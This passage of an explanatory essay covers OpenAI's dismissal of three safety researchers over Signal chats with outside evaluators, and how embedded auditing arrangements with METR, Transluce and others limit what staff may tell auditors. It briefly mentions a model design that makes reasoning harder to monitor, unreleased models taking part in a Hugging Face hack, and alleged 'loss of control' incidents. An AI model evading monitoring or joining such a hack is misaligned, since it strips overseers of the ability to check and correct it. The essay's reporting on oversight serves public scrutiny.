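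A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, names the recipients as the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The three wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

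### What remains unproven

The two sides agree that OpenAI investigated and dismissed the researchers, but they agree on little else, as Hindustan Times and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* report.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke its rules on sensitive information more than once | They were outspoken about safety or worked with outside researchers |
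| Did they reveal secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information, partly in ways unrelated to an outside evaluator | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
| Why did Signal matter? | OpenAI had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security precaution, according to Korbak |
| What did Wang do with an executive's email? | The access itself was not the problem | She opened a sensitive email by mistake, told nobody outside what it said and reported it at once |

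OpenAI has not published evidence that any of the three researchers leaked anything, and all three say it never gave them a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. The researchers have not produced evidence that an executive wanted to punish them for their views.

An employee's use of disappearing messages is weak evidence that she leaked. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that she did. If 90% of leakers would use disappearing messages, but so would 60% of innocent people in the same job, finding the setting on her phone should raise that chance only to about 14%. However, an innocent employee can't use deleted messages to clear herself.

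The researchers' history at OpenAI gives some reason to doubt that the company simply wanted to get rid of critics. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, and the company had trusted him with the METR investigation. But OpenAI might tolerate a critical post and still object to an employee who helped outsiders see more than executives wanted.

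OpenAI's explanation to Wang is also hard to understand. She says the company told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's inbox, and that she had asked it to remove her access nearly a year earlier. A spokeswoman later said the access was not the problem. If so, OpenAI must have objected to something else she did, but it has not said publicly what.

Even if the breach was real, it could have been a pretext for dismissal. If ten employees had used Signal to talk to outside researchers, OpenAI could have dismissed only the most outspoken and truthfully said that they had broken a rule. It would therefore help to know whether the other people OpenAI questioned had done the same things and kept their jobs.

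OpenAI may also have made an honest mistake. In *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026), an October NPR interview with Balesni and Korbak, Balesni said that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. Elsewhere he was less certain, writing that part of him wished the cause was "just a badly executed investigation" combined with paranoia and lack of sleep (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

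OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said OpenAI had earlier given him an official warning for sending the board a memo about the company's poor security, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. An employee who remembers the first dispute is less likely to trust the company's account of the second, though two disputed cases do not prove a pattern of retaliation.

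### After the dismissals

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and keep letting its staff talk openly with safety researchers elsewhere. In a staff memo shortly after the company dismissed these researchers, one of its research leaders "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. No AI company would announce that it opposed open dialogue. The memo is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, and employees would learn more from what happens to the next person who works closely with an outside group.

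Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an obvious interest in the matter, but it is easy to believe. Colleagues who don't know the reason for a dismissal have cause to be careful, as was also true when the executive who opposed "adult mode" was dismissed.

Legal protection for the three looks doubtful. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups. He thought there probably shouldn't be one, though he reserved judgement on whether the dismissals were right. The researchers had also raised concerns internally, and a claim based on those reports might be stronger. None of the three is known to have sued.

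Congressman Greg Casar quickly responded that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to demand information from the company. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit could make internal documents public, but because it is about the incidents, a court may never have to decide why OpenAI dismissed anyone.

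### Consulting an outsider or leaking to one

Safety researchers often need to talk to people at other organisations. An outside expert may know whether another developer has solved a problem, and can say that a safeguard is inadequate without risking her job. But a company can't let every employee decide which of its secrets to discuss and with whom.

Suppose OpenAI has authorised the researcher from the opening section to discuss her tests with METR. If she sends METR her prompts through a company channel, she is consulting an outsider with permission. If she sends the same prompts through Signal, METR learns nothing extra, but the company can't check what she sent. If she also describes the model's design to explain why monitoring fails, she may reveal a secret that her permission didn't cover. And if somebody at METR repeats the description to a journalist, she will probably face an investigation,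 even though she never intended a leak.

Greenblatt's several roles made the line especially hard to see. He had written a policy proposal, worked for Redwood Research and helped METR with an investigation that OpenAI had approved. Korbak messaged him on both OpenAI's messaging system and Signal. One conversation between them could have covered the hack, which fell within Korbak's job, and the design of future models, which probably did not.

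OpenAI has a safety reason as well as a commercial one for keeping its designs secret. Pachocki worried that The Information's story could start an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. Describing a technique that makes models both more capable and harder to monitor, even as a warning, could lead competitors to copy it.

But secrecy also makes it harder to prevent such a race. Companies can't credibly agree to avoid a design unless an outsider who knows something about how their models work can check that they are avoiding it. The dismissed researchers therefore asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help even if they were strict. For example, employees who had to guess what was allowed might say nothing about either test results or designs, but a rule that prohibited only discussing designs would let them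 talk freely about test results.

Anthropic has published at least part of such a rule. When it announced in October that it would give METR's staff "employee-like access", it told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. An employee there can therefore be fairly sure she is allowed to tell METR about a skipped test.

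Under the exception, someone who shared Balesni's concern could tell METR that a new model's reasoning was becoming harder to follow, but perhaps not that a particular design was responsible. METR could then confirm the problem without learning that it resulted from the company's choice of design.

### What staff may tell the evaluators

In 2024 the signatories of the Right to Warn letter asked for a way to raise concerns anonymously with an independent organisation that had the right expertise. Outside evaluators understand the technology and don't report to the company's managers, so they could fill this role if staff were allowed to approach them privately.

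Anthropic's arrangement with METR includes office space, hardware, and internal tools and systems, so employees would presumably meet the evaluators at work. OpenAI's arrangements with four organisations, announced on 16 November, are more restrictive. If an employee contacts Apollo Research's team without being approved by OpenAI in advance, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

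This rule most discourages the employees evaluators most need to hear from. Employees who are happy to be on a list of approved interviewees probably have less to hide from their managers. Someone who wants to report that her manager buried a test result would have to let OpenAI know that she wanted to talk. She could report it anonymously through the company's hotline, but then OpenAI would be investigating itself.

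Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Staff argue in those messages, so an evaluator who could read them might find a disagreement that nobody had thought to mention. OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

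One of the four, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, has published its terms in detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining the company's tests for deception and other misbehaviour. OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

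Transluce does have a route to the board, but it must first take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate the disagreement to executives and the Safety and Security Committee and, if that isn't enough, raise it with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report. If an engineer tells Transluce that a test is misleading and Transluce agrees, no executive can keep that conclusion from the directors. The public will learn less, because Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

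thezvi notes that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An employee who saw the company break a rule and reported it to the assessors would therefore be telling people who aren't assigned to check for that. OpenAI gave METR a narrower task than METR had proposed, and the two had not yet settled the scope of a second task.

The dismissed researchers saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was going on. Anthropic's staff could become afraid too, however generous its terms, if they conclude from events at OpenAI that helping auditors could harm their careers. Both arrangements are too new to show how freely staff will talk.

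### Researchers and executives in November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, describes a deeper disagreement. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the newest models could be released safely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared the executives would choose profits over safety.

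Some employees thought the problems had technical solutions, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. People also disagreed about whether to keep the most capable models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The objection is fair, since unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face hack.

In public, executives voiced concerns similar to those of their worried staff. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at its own expense. The employees who spoke to Mills doubted that their leaders would act on such statements when money was at stake. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

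Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a tiny and unrepresentative part of two large companies. People who think their executives are handling the risks well have little reason to call a journalist. Some of the sources may not have been employees, since Mills also spoke to people outside the companies. The report is therefore good evidence of a serious disagreement, but a poor basis for estimating how many people are on each side.

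This section covers only cases that became public. When a researcher raises a concern and her manager quickly fixes it, reporters don't hear about it, so internal channels look worse than they are. Reporters also don't hear about concerns that researchers never raise, which makes the channels look better than they are.

The public can see the same number of disputes at two companies that handle safety concerns very differently. Suppose staff at one company have 100 concerns in a year and raise 90. Managers deal properly with 88, and the other two end in an angry resignation and a newspaper story. At another company, staff also have 100 concerns but are so afraid that they raise only two. Managers dismiss both, and these also end in a resignation and a newspaper story.

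Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. An employee may have asked for the delay, or executives may have decided on it before anyone complained.
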